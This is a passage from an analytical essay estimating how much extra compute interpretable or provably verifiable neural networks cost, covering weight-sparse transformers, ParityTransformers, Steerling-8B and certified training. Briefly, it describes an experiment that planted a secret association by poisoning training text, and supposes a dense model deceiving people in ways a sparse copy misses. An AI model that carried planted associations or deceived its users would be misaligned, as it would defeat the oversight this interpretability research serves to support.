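Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates 2.1, compared with 2.83 in an earlier study of the same period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual pairs of models and found values from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but it calls the method quite unreliable.

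| Multiplier k | Delay if g = 2 | Delay if g = 3 | Delay if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7 weeks | 5 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

These delays assume that the developer's budget stays the same, but budgets for the most compute-intensive models have been growing by about a factor of 5 a year. A developer that keeps up with its rivals' spending trails them by ln k / ln(5g) years, which is about ten months for k = 10 and g = 3. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The developer would therefore have spent as much as its largest competitors on a model only slightly ahead of what people can run at home.

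A constant multiplier produces a constant lag. But if the ratio of exponents is the LSTM's and budgets grow fivefold a year, the multiplier grows by a factor of 1.87 a year. At g = 3, the restricted design then falls almost three months further behind every year, even if its developer matches its rivals' spending.

The formula also assumes that every improvement works for the restricted design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give some reason for optimism. They paired model recipes with text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained the resulting models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models only 3.7 times. Cleaner text should help a restricted transformer about as much as an ordinary one. But a new form of attention might not fit the restricted design, and then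 somebody would have to rework it or do without it.

All of these rates may be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Since early 2026 the pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025. More computation, better data and better methods may all have contributed, so the figure doesn't translate directly into a new g. If g has risen, a given multiplier now means a shorter delay but not a smaller disadvantage, since rivals also gain more in each month of delay.

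### The price of using a model

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If g were 13 in the formula, a tenfold multiplier would mean a delay of 11 months instead of 2.1 years.

But this is the price of using an existing model. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Part of such a drop comes from cheaper chips, and part may come from competition, since the first company to reach a new level of performance can briefly charge a premium. That would fit Roodman and Bye's finding that the price of a given level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold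 a year two years later. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate of about 3.2-fold a year, which is based on the prices of open models on the same science test and removes the effect of better hardware.

These figures bear on one part of the tax, the cost a restriction adds to every answer. None of them measures how fast training gets cheaper.

### An example in dollars

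Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If we assume the owner spreads the up-front cost over five years, the center costs $8.5 billion a year. A training run that occupies all of it for three months costs about $2.1 billion.

A multiplier of 1.1 adds about $200 million to that run. A multiplier of 10 adds $19 billion, and the developer must either use ten such centers for three months or use one for two and a half years. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, the tenfold run would take about half a year of Anthropic's entire computing and infrastructure budget, including the money it needs for research and for serving customers. At a multiplier of 100 the run would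 cost over $200 billion, and at 1,000 over $2 trillion.

Running a model can take more computation than training it. Reading or producing a token takes about two operations per weight, a third of what training on a token takes. Running the model therefore takes more computation in total once customers have put more than three times as many tokens through it as it was trained on. For the trillion-weight model in the first table, that is about 49 trillion tokens.

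So it matters whether a restriction makes a model slower to learn or slower to run. The bottleneck model of Mack and colleagues needed far more data, which its developer would pay for once, but it also took 22 percent longer per token. If the same slowdown applied in use, a company that would otherwise spend $10 billion serving its model would pay another $2.2 billion. A design that needed ten times as many weights per token to match its rivals would add $90 billion, which could be ruinous even if a donor paid for the training.

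### What chips are good at

So far the bill has been measured in operations, but developers pay for time on chips, and chips do some operations far faster than others. Most AI training runs on graphics processors or similar chips, which are especially fast at multiplying large dense matrices (tables of numbers with few zeros).

Fetching numbers from memory often takes longer than computing with them. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but it can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. That is about 300 operations for every byte. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and applying it to one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The chip therefore has to apply each weight it fetches to about 300 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy. Large dense matrices make this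 easy, because every token in a batch uses every weight.

Skipping multiplications by zero in a sparse network saves less work than the number of zeros suggests, because chips handle weights in blocks. Suppose a chip multiplies tiles of 16 by 16 weights and can skip a tile only if all 256 are zero. If one weight in ten is nonzero and the positions are random, fewer than one tile in 100 billion is empty, so the chip saves almost nothing. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. At random positions, 77 percent of the tiles would then be empty, so a network with a thousandth of the weights would still take almost a quarter of the work of a dense one.

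A program can instead store only the nonzero weights and their positions. But the positions take up memory, and the chip has to fetch scattered numbers to do very little arithmetic, which is what it does worst. Nvidia's chips have supported one kind of fine-grained sparsity since 2020, but it requires a regular pattern of two zeros in every group of four weights and at best doubles the speed.

Training is also difficult because nobody knows in advance which connections the network will need. Gao and colleagues update all the weights at each step and then set all but the largest to zero. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again later, so the program keeps computing and storing updates for the whole matrix. The researchers call their models extremely inefficient to train and deploy, and think the models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

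### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker named this situation in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Much of the mathematics behind them was in place by the end of the 1980s, but they succeeded only once researchers could run them on graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games. Hooker suggests that capsule networks, a design for computer vision, may be among the losers because their unusual operations ran poorly on the chips of the time.

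Successful architectures then gain a further advantage from hardware. Chip makers design for the workloads their customers already have, so each generation of chips suits dense matrices better and puts researchers who try something else at a greater disadvantage. This complicates the bitter lesson, since transformers may have beaten other designs partly because they turn nearly everything into large matrix multiplications. The result might have been different on other chips.

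Some of the extra computing power measured for an analyzable architecture may therefore be due to the chip, but a developer still has to train on the chips that exist. Somebody could build a processor for scattered weights, but a chip maker would want to see demand first, and demand would require a sparse model good enough to sell. Better hardware also wouldn't fix a worse scaling exponent or a higher loss floor.

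### Why experts spread and finer sparsity did not

One form of sparsity, mixture-of-experts, did become widely used. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token.

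The method suits the chip because each expert is a dense matrix. Suppose a batch has 4,096 tokens, and the router sends each one to 8 of 64 experts. The average expert then receives 512 tokens, more than the 300 or so that make fetching its weights worthwhile. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate from earlier studies that mixture-of-experts models are about twice as efficient to train as dense ones. Developers adopted this restriction because it saved them money.

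Mixture-of-experts does little for interpretability. Gao and colleagues count such models as dense because almost all the weights inside each expert are nonzero. Dividing the experts until each one stands for a single concept would be inefficient. Mack and colleagues point out that most concepts are rare, so a given one may come up only once in a batch, and the chip would then fetch that expert's weights for a single token. Developers of ordinary mixture-of-experts models avoid this problem by training the router to spread tokens evenly, but that doesn't work when each expert stands for one concept, because some concepts occur more often than others.

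Mack and colleagues avoided the problem by computing the concepts' directions instead of storing them. Each feature in their bottleneck has a number, and the chip computes the feature's direction from that number's binary digits. For each coordinate, it counts the ones among a chosen set of digits and makes the coordinate positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd. Feature 13, for example, is 1101 in binary. A coordinate that uses the first and last digits has two ones and is positive, while a coordinate that uses only the first digit has one and is negative. With a suitable choice of digits, any two features end up at nearly right angles. The calculation takes a few fast operations and doesn't read from main memory, so a rare feature takes hardly more time to use than a common one, and the model is only slightly slower per token. Most of the extra computation in training comes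 from the additional data the model needs, and a chip better suited to sparsity would not reduce that part.

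## What it costs to build language models that people can understand

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making serious decisions should use models they can understand instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. She called it a myth that accuracy requires opacity. One example was predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Some US courts use COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that can draw on more than a hundred facts about a person. Rudin's group found a one-sentence rule that was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three prior offenses.

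This reasoning works best for tabular data, where each column, such as age or number of prior offenses, already means something to a person. The outcome also depends on many factors that no column records. This limits the accuracy of every model, and many very different models come close to the limit. When so many models are about equally accurate, at least one is likely to be simple.

Language models have neither advantage. Their inputs are tokens, and nobody has sorted the ideas in a text into columns, so the company Guide Labs had to build its own library of 33,732 concepts before it could train a model on them. Language models aren't nearly tied in performance either, because more computation still lowers the loss. Rudin also pointed to understandable models for images, so the argument isn't confined to tables, but the cost for language has to be measured. Researchers have measured it,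 with varying care, for three designs.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse transformers, with as few as one nonzero weight in 1,000, on Python code. They started with a dense network and gradually removed connections over the first half of training. They also limited activations, though less strictly, keeping a quarter of them at each point. With so few connections, the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

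The researchers then wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a program, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. They froze neurons and other internal values at their averages, so that these no longer responded to the input, and left active only those the task needed. Dense models with the same overall loss needed circuits about 16 times as large.

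The nine-connection circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (individual neurons or other single values). Early in the network, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention step gives most of its weight to positions where the first neuron was active and copies the second neuron's value from there. That value determines which mark the model writes. The model can still do its task when everything outside such a circuit is frozen, but it fails when only the circuit is frozen.

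Understanding a model's circuit for closing brackets let Gao and colleagues predict when it would fail. The model tells a nested list from a simple one by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and comparing the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a nested list wrongly if the list was long enough, and it did. They could also fool it with an unmatched bracket in a comment. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar capability, which suggests that those models use a similar method.

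The team explained three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Most of the network around them remains unexplained. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and tracing them without a task in mind seems feasible. The bracket circuit's components have 283, plus 1,217 through parts left out of the simplified account, and the researchers doubt anyone could trace that circuit without a task in mind.

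The 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute that Gao and colleagues estimate applies to both training and use. Better methods could remove some of this increase. For example, many neurons stop responding during training, and better methods might keep them useful.

Training on more data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so the usual way to recover lost capability makes the models somewhat less interpretable. Making the network wider while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability, but the team couldn't keep its models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists that limit and the high cost of training as open problems.

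Later work restricts less of the network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes a model that joins a sparse core to a dense output stage and recovers more of the lost capability than a fully sparse one. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) leaves the weights unrestricted and lets only the most active neurons in each ordinary layer pass on their values. Its neurons scored 0.866 on an automatic test of how well a short description predicts their activity, and moderately widening the network could make up for extreme sparsity. These results suggest that the range of 100 to 1,000 applies to one demanding design rather than to interpretability in general.

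### ParityTransformers

The bottleneck model of Mack and colleagues also restricts activations, but it uses a separate list of features instead of the neurons. Before each ordinary layer, the network converts its current state into a sum of a few features, 48 out of about 33,000 in the smaller version. The layer receives only that sum, so it can use only those features.

Scoring every feature for every token would be slow, so the network searches from the top of a hierarchy. It scores a first group of features, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and then scores only the features linked to those. Each feature's direction comes from the binary digits of its number, as described earlier, and a theorem limits how much any two directions can overlap. The maximum overlap is about 0.04 in the larger model, compared with 0.31 for neighboring arrows in the toy model's pentagon.

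The table multiplies the extra training data by the extra time per token, as in the earlier estimate for the larger model. The last row shows a version of the small model with a deeper hierarchy.

| Restricted model | Training tokens, restricted and dense | Extra data | Extra time per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion weights | 20 billion, 3.0 billion | 6.7× | 1.22× | 8× |
| 203 million weights | 20 billion, 2.13 billion | 9.4× | 1.47× | 14× |
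| 203 million, deeper hierarchy | 20 billion, 2.13 billion | 9.4× | 2.06× | 19× |

The figures for the small model imply a value of 14, the upper end of the range that Mack and colleagues give for the large one. That comparison doesn't establish that the tax falls as models grow, because the large dense model is a poor standard of comparison. It trained on only 2.3 tokens per weight, when about 20 would be efficient. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a smaller dense model with more data could have reached the same loss with almost 40 percent less computation.

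If both designs could use their best size and the formula held for both, the tax would be about 13 for the large pair and 12 for the small one, so the apparent decline would disappear. These figures are rough because the formula comes from other data and from ordinary transformers. Still, a developer planning a larger run would do better to assume a tax of 12 or 13 than one of 8 and falling.

The researchers edited features to test whether they affect the model's answers. For example, a model tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she". They replaced features one at a time with those from a sentence about a doctor and counted how many replacements it took to change the pronoun. For comparison, they did the same with features that sparse autoencoders had found in a dense model. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits in all three tests of this kind, though the difference was smaller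 on a task that depends mostly on attention.

Pushing the text toward a chosen topic worked better in the ParityTransformer than in the dense model, with a top score of about 0.23 against 0.18, and the text stayed more fluent. The ParityTransformer's features also have a clearer role in the computation, but they are not easier to describe. On an automatic test of explainability, they scored 0.80, while the features of two kinds of autoencoder scored 0.86 and 0.89.

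The attention steps in ParityTransformers have no bottleneck. Adding one left the loss similar but made the features harder to interpret. The ordinary layers also remain dense inside, so a reader can see what enters a layer but not how it produces its output. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with learned vectors called prototypes, each of which gathers information from across the text. Some prototypes come to represent concepts that a person can name, such as "woman", without anyone labeling them. The design's computation also grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas that of ordinary attention grows with the square of the length. That gives developers a reason to adopt the design even if they don't care about interpretability, provided it performs comparably to ordinary transformers at much larger scale.

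### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model with 8 billion weights as the first inherently interpretable language model. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next one. Just before the output, a concept layer splits the network's final list of numbers into three parts:

final state = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder.

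The known concepts come from the library Guide Labs built by extracting short descriptive tags from millions of documents and merging them into concepts. The company then trained an annotator that labeled more than a trillion tokens of training text. The roughly 101,000 unknown concepts have no labels and are meant to represent patterns missing from the library. The remainder is whatever neither set accounts for.

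Suppose the final state is (3, 1), the known concepts add up to (2, 0.5) and the unknown ones to (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a remainder of (0.5, 0). If a token's score is the sum of the two coordinates, the total is 4. Known concepts contribute 2.5, unknown ones 1 and the remainder 0.5. The concepts account for 87.5 percent of the score, close to the 87.6 percent average that Madsen and colleagues report for Steerling-8B. The split is exact because the last step of a transformer only multiplies and adds. The score can be split by individual concept in the same way, so a user can see that "Risk and Danger" contributed to a sentence about investing and can turn that concept up or down.

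The example also shows why the design reduces performance so little. If the network recognized no concepts at all, the remainder would be (3, 1) and the score would still be 4, so the concept layer by itself doesn't limit the model. Only training pushes the network to use the concepts, by rewarding it for matching the labels and randomly switching off part of the remainder.

Madsen and colleagues tested models with 1.5 billion weights without a remainder, so that everything had to pass through concepts. The loss was higher from the start and never recovered. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense on which guessing scores 25 percent, leveled off at about 31 percent instead of 36. They judged the damage too large and kept the remainder. They did not estimate how many times more compute a model without it would need to perform as well.

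The network before the concept layer is also an ordinary dense one. Readers can see from the layer that the concept "Risk and Danger" raised a word's score, but not how billions of weights activated that concept. A short forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts did not drive its decisions. Editing a concept does change the output, so the objection is too strong for the last step, but it is a fair worry about everything before it.

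### The claim of a fixed tax

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes interpretability as a small, constant overhead. For evidence, Madsen and colleagues compared four families of models: ordinary next-token models, diffusion models, and versions of each with the concept layer added. For each family, they trained models of several sizes at four computing budgets and fitted curves to the best results.

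The study used only four budgets, and they cover a narrow range. The largest is 17 times the smallest for the plain families and 31 times for those with concepts. The study describes its range as three orders of magnitude, but it reaches that only by including Steerling-8B, and Guide Labs did not train a plain model of that size for comparison. The two kinds of family also had different budgets, because the concept layer makes up 89 percent of the weights in the smallest models, compared with 4 percent in Steerling-8B.

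In the fitted curves, the concept layer's overhead changes with scale. Loss fell faster with added computation when the layer was present: the exponent rose from 0.060 to 0.070 for next-token models and from 0.053 to 0.072 for diffusion models. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the layer's shrinking share of the network, which is plausible, but it means the slope can't be projected far beyond the data. The exponent for the best model size rose for one model type and fell for the other. Adding the concept layer also lowered the estimated loss floor for next-token models from 1.86 to 1.19. Taken literally, this would mean that the extra constraint eventually lets a model predict text far better than one without it. But the 90 percent interval for the lower figure runs from 0.61 to 1.36, and models this small can't establish where the floor is.

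The study gives the plain models' losses only in plots, which allow a rough estimate of the multiplier. The largest concept models had about three times the computing budget of the largest plain ones but ended at a similar loss, or a slightly higher one in the next-token pair. That suggests a multiplier of around 3, possibly more, at these budgets. It may well be lower at 8 billion weights, where the concept layer is relatively small. The estimate leaves out the computation for labeling a trillion tokens, though a developer would have to do that only once for each collection of text.

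Guide Labs also used its small models to predict Steerling-8B's loss. The prediction was 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. On the company's own fitted curve, that gap of 0.11 corresponds to roughly a threefold difference in computation. Steerling-8B trained on a different mix of text, so the concept layer may not be the cause. Even so, the prediction error is as large as the penalty that the study was designed to measure.

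The company also claims, more surprisingly, that models become easier to understand as they grow. All four measures of interpretability it tracked improved with more computation. Three of these improvements are expected, because two of the measures are losses that training directly reduces, and the third, the share of the score that comes from concepts, improves when training shrinks the remainder. The fourth measure is more informative because training doesn't target it. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matches the words it promotes, and Steerling-8B averaged 3.77. A follow-up, Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), reports that larger models separate concepts more cleanly and that more data makes the concepts match human ideas more closely.

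People had more trouble with the concept library itself. When shown the words most typical of a concept, they found a recognizable idea in 55 percent of cases and noise in 17 percent. Steering a model by its concepts has worked about as well as putting the concept in the prompt. On a combined score for staying on topic and writing well, the finished Steerling-8B reached 1.148 with steering, while an earlier version reached 1.156 with prompting.

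Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged about 58, though Madsen and colleagues stress that these used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in their training data. Steerling-8B beats Llama 2, a 2023 model that scored 48.2, but better training text could explain that. It trails OLMo 2, the best of the six, by almost 16 points. Guide Labs sells this approach and has an interest in reporting a small loss in performance, but it published enough detail for others to check its results.

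### The tax grows with what people can read

The designs differ in size, data and method, so their taxes aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the pattern is hard to miss.

| Design | What a person can read | Largest model | Estimated multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Individual connections, for simple tasks | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 |
| ParityTransformer | The inputs to each ordinary layer | 1.3 billion weights | 8 to 14, or about 13 against a well-sized dense model |
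| Steerling-8B | The last step before the output | 8 billion weights | Perhaps 3 in small models, unknown at full size |

Steerling-8B's overhead is low, but the model provides much less understanding than weight-sparse models do, so it doesn't show that their overhead is avoidable. Before estimating the overhead of interpretability, a developer has to decide which questions about the model people should be able to answer.

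### What post-hoc interpretability offers for less

Post-hoc analysis doesn't reduce a dense model's capability, and the developer can choose how much to spend on the analysis and when to stop. An analyzable architecture is justified only if it makes the model easier to understand than post-hoc analysis does, by enough to make up for its lower capability and added expense.

Post-hoc methods already work on commercial models. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, and when the researchers replaced them with features for another state, the model named that state's capital instead. Mack and colleagues cite an earlier count of as many as 34 million interpretable features in another Claude model. No weight-sparse model can answer questions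 about state capitals, so for now only post-hoc methods apply to the systems people use.

Autoencoders trained after the model also take little compute. In one experiment, Mack and colleagues planted a secret association in a model by altering 1,024 places in its training text, then tried to find the altered documents using the model's internal features. Autoencoders trained afterward did about as well as the built-in features, although precision was low for both. Each autoencoder learned from about 82 million tokens, less than half a percent of the 20 billion used to train the model. A developer would need one for each layer it wanted to examine, but that would still take far less compute than a tenfold increase in the whole training run.

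The explanations developers get for this expense are incomplete. The Anthropic team said its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Gao and colleagues say the method doesn't fully explain why attention picks out certain positions, and that its general map of connections between features is so noisy that researchers have to repeat the analysis for each prompt. They also describe earlier circuits built from autoencoder features that had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections, even for behaviors that were not especially complicated.

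The features an autoencoder finds may be partly artifacts of the autoencoder. Besides the result on untrained networks, Mack and colleagues cite a 2026 study that replaced parts of an autoencoder with random noise. These versions matched properly trained ones on standard tests of explainability, concept detection and editing, so a good score is weak evidence that a feature plays a real part in the model's computation. This is the best argument for building the structure into the model, since a ParityTransformer's layers can compute only with that structure.

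The argument for building interpretable features into a model is harder to make to a company that has to pay for them. In tests by Mack and colleagues, the built-in features detected concepts slightly better than the autoencoders' features did, scoring 0.80 against 0.79 and 0.77. They needed fewer edits to change an answer but were somewhat harder to describe. An improvement of that size is worth having at equal cost, but few developers would pay 8 to 14 times as much for it. Every advance in post-hoc methods also makes the restricted design harder to justify, unless the buyer needs a guarantee that only the restricted design can give.

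### Bridges from sparse models to dense ones

Since weight-sparse models are unlikely to reach the frontier, Gao and colleagues suggest using one to explain a dense model. They start with a finished dense model and train a sparse one alongside it, adding a bridge at every layer that converts the activations of one model into those of the other. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. If this succeeds, the sparse model works as a readable copy of the dense one.

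In one test, the researchers found the value in the sparse model that records whether a string opened with a single or a double quotation mark. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark, changed the sparse model's value to the one for a single mark, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, which made a line of code ending in "return True" look like one ending in "while True", had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers in both cases.

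One of two ways to take this further is to train a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for circuits that recur in larger dense models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. A sparse equivalent would take 100 to 1,000 times as many, or between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶, which is about as much as a frontier run, although better data and methods since 2020 would reduce the figure considerably. A company would have to use that much compute on a model that it could use for research but hardly sell.

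The other is to build a bridged sparse model for one narrow but important kind of behavior, such as deception or refusing a dangerous request. The high multiplier would then apply only to that behavior, and customers would keep using the dense model. But a sparse copy trained on examples of deception explains only the deception in those examples. Someone would still have to show that the dense model doesn't deceive people in ways the copy never learned.

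## What it costs to build networks whose behaviour can be proved

Readable features tell a developer little about inputs that nobody has tried. A proof covers those inputs too. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) writes the task as

for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S,

where Φ is the network, X the set of allowed inputs and S the set of forbidden outputs. For an image classifier, X might be every picture in which each color value is within 2 levels (out of 255) of a certain photo of a stop sign, and S every answer except "stop sign". Testing can only sample the pictures in X.

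### Bounding a network with two neurons

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), output y = 2a + 2b − 1.

The specification is that y never exceeds 1. This holds because, for each input x, one neuron is 0 and the other equals |x|, so y = 2|x| − 1.

The simplest way to attempt a proof is to calculate the range of possible values at each step of the network. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the calculation doesn't account for a and b never being large at the same time.

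The error grows with depth. If y becomes the input to an identical pair of neurons, the true output still lies between −1 and 1. But the interval calculation starts with the range −1 to 3, so its upper bound rises to 7.

| Layers | True maximum | Interval bound | Combinations of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 2,047 | 1,024 |

Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If x is at least 0, then b = 0 and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. The case of negative x works the same way. But every further layer doubles the number of combinations. (In this chain a tool could merge the cases after each layer, because only one number passes to the next. A real layer passes on thousands of related numbers, and merging loses the relations between them.)

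### Why exact proofs are hard

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably stable networks, cites a 2017 proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, and nobody has found one.

Verification is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is true. Each letter becomes an input between 0 and 1. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1, so the network can flag anything in between. The expression 1 − ReLU(C − A − B) is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. A tool that could always determine quickly whether all the clauses can equal 1 at once would also solve the puzzle quickly. With 100 letters,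 there are about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false.

Worst cases needn't be typical, though. Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition. The latest one included 100 puzzles of this kind with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Good tools avoid splitting most neurons into cases. The solver introduced in *Reluplex* (2017) treats a network as linear equations plus ReLU conditions. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), it lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU condition, repairs the violations as it goes, and often finishes without splitting many neurons.

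The best current tools replace intervals with straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two limits cancels x and shows that a + b is at most 1. So y is at most 1, which proves the specification without splitting it into cases. The lines also leave gaps. At x = 0, the first line allows 0.5 although the neuron's output is 0. If the gaps prevent a proof, the tool splits a neuron or the input range in two, calculates tighter bounds for each part, and drops every part it can prove safe. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, does this on graphics processors.

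### The size of the networks

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, either with a proof or with a counterexample. Its results on four sets of problems show how little the number of weights says about difficulty.

| Network | Weights | Problems | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
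| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, weights mostly ±1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

Some of the VGG16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are harder to verify for their size because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Their designers had already made them shallow and narrow, replaced one standard component, and removed the problems that a simple method could prove.

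Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the winner's 123 is the safer figure. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and these 200 problems are a poor test for false proofs because the designers had left out most cases with a counterexample.

Developers seldom publish the sizes of frontier models, but DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGG16 and about ten million times as many as those transformers. For language models, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves results about individual attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, but not about the model as a whole.

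Researchers can prove guarantees about larger networks if they design the networks to make the proofs easy. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained an image classifier with 2 billion weights in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. If the top answer leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the image can change the answer, and one run of the network is enough to prove this. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the classifier was right on 57.0 percent of images, and on 41.2 percent it was both right and guaranteed not to change its answer under small changes to the image.

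The guarantee covers very small changes, such as shifting one color value of one pixel by 36 levels out of 255, or every value in a 224-by-224 image by less than a tenth of a level. DeepSeek-V3 is still more than 300 times as large, and it uses attention, which Hu and colleagues left out because its sensitivity is hard to limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees for changes of comparable size.

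### Accuracy lost to certified training

Ordinary training leaves networks so sensitive that the property to be proved often has a counterexample. Certified training calculates bounds like those above at every step and trains the network on the worst result they allow. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Ordinary networks classify more than 95 percent of the images correctly. The table shows the newest results, from Ladner and colleagues and from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

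| Network | Allowed change per color value | Right | Right and provably stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues, standard width | 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Ladner and colleagues, wider | 2 levels | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| *Adversarial Distillation* | 2 levels | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| Ladner and colleagues, standard width | 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Ladner and colleagues, wider | 8 levels | 57.7% | 34.6% |
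| *Adversarial Distillation* | 8 levels | 53.7% | 35.8% |

A change of 8 levels is about 3 percent of the brightness range. Training for a guarantee against it lowers ordinary accuracy by roughly 40 points, and the guarantee holds for only about a third of the images. Slightly better results exist at 8 levels. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity have long held the record there.

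At 2 levels, widening the network raised ordinary accuracy but lowered the provable share by almost 6 points. The wider network may be no less stable, since the tool ran out of time on 14 percent of its images, compared with 7 percent for the narrower one. A larger network can therefore lose certified accuracy merely because it is harder to analyze.

More data and computation help. Hu and colleagues doubled the size of their CIFAR-10 network and added training images generated by another model. Ordinary accuracy rose from 85.0 to 92.7 percent, and certified accuracy rose from 73.2 to 81.7 percent. The certified figures allow the same small total change to the image as on ImageNet. The gap between ordinary and certified accuracy shrank only slightly, from 11.8 to 11.0 points. On part of ImageNet, with a larger allowed change, using 16 times as many weights raised ordinary accuracy by 11 points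 and certified accuracy by 7, so the gap widened.

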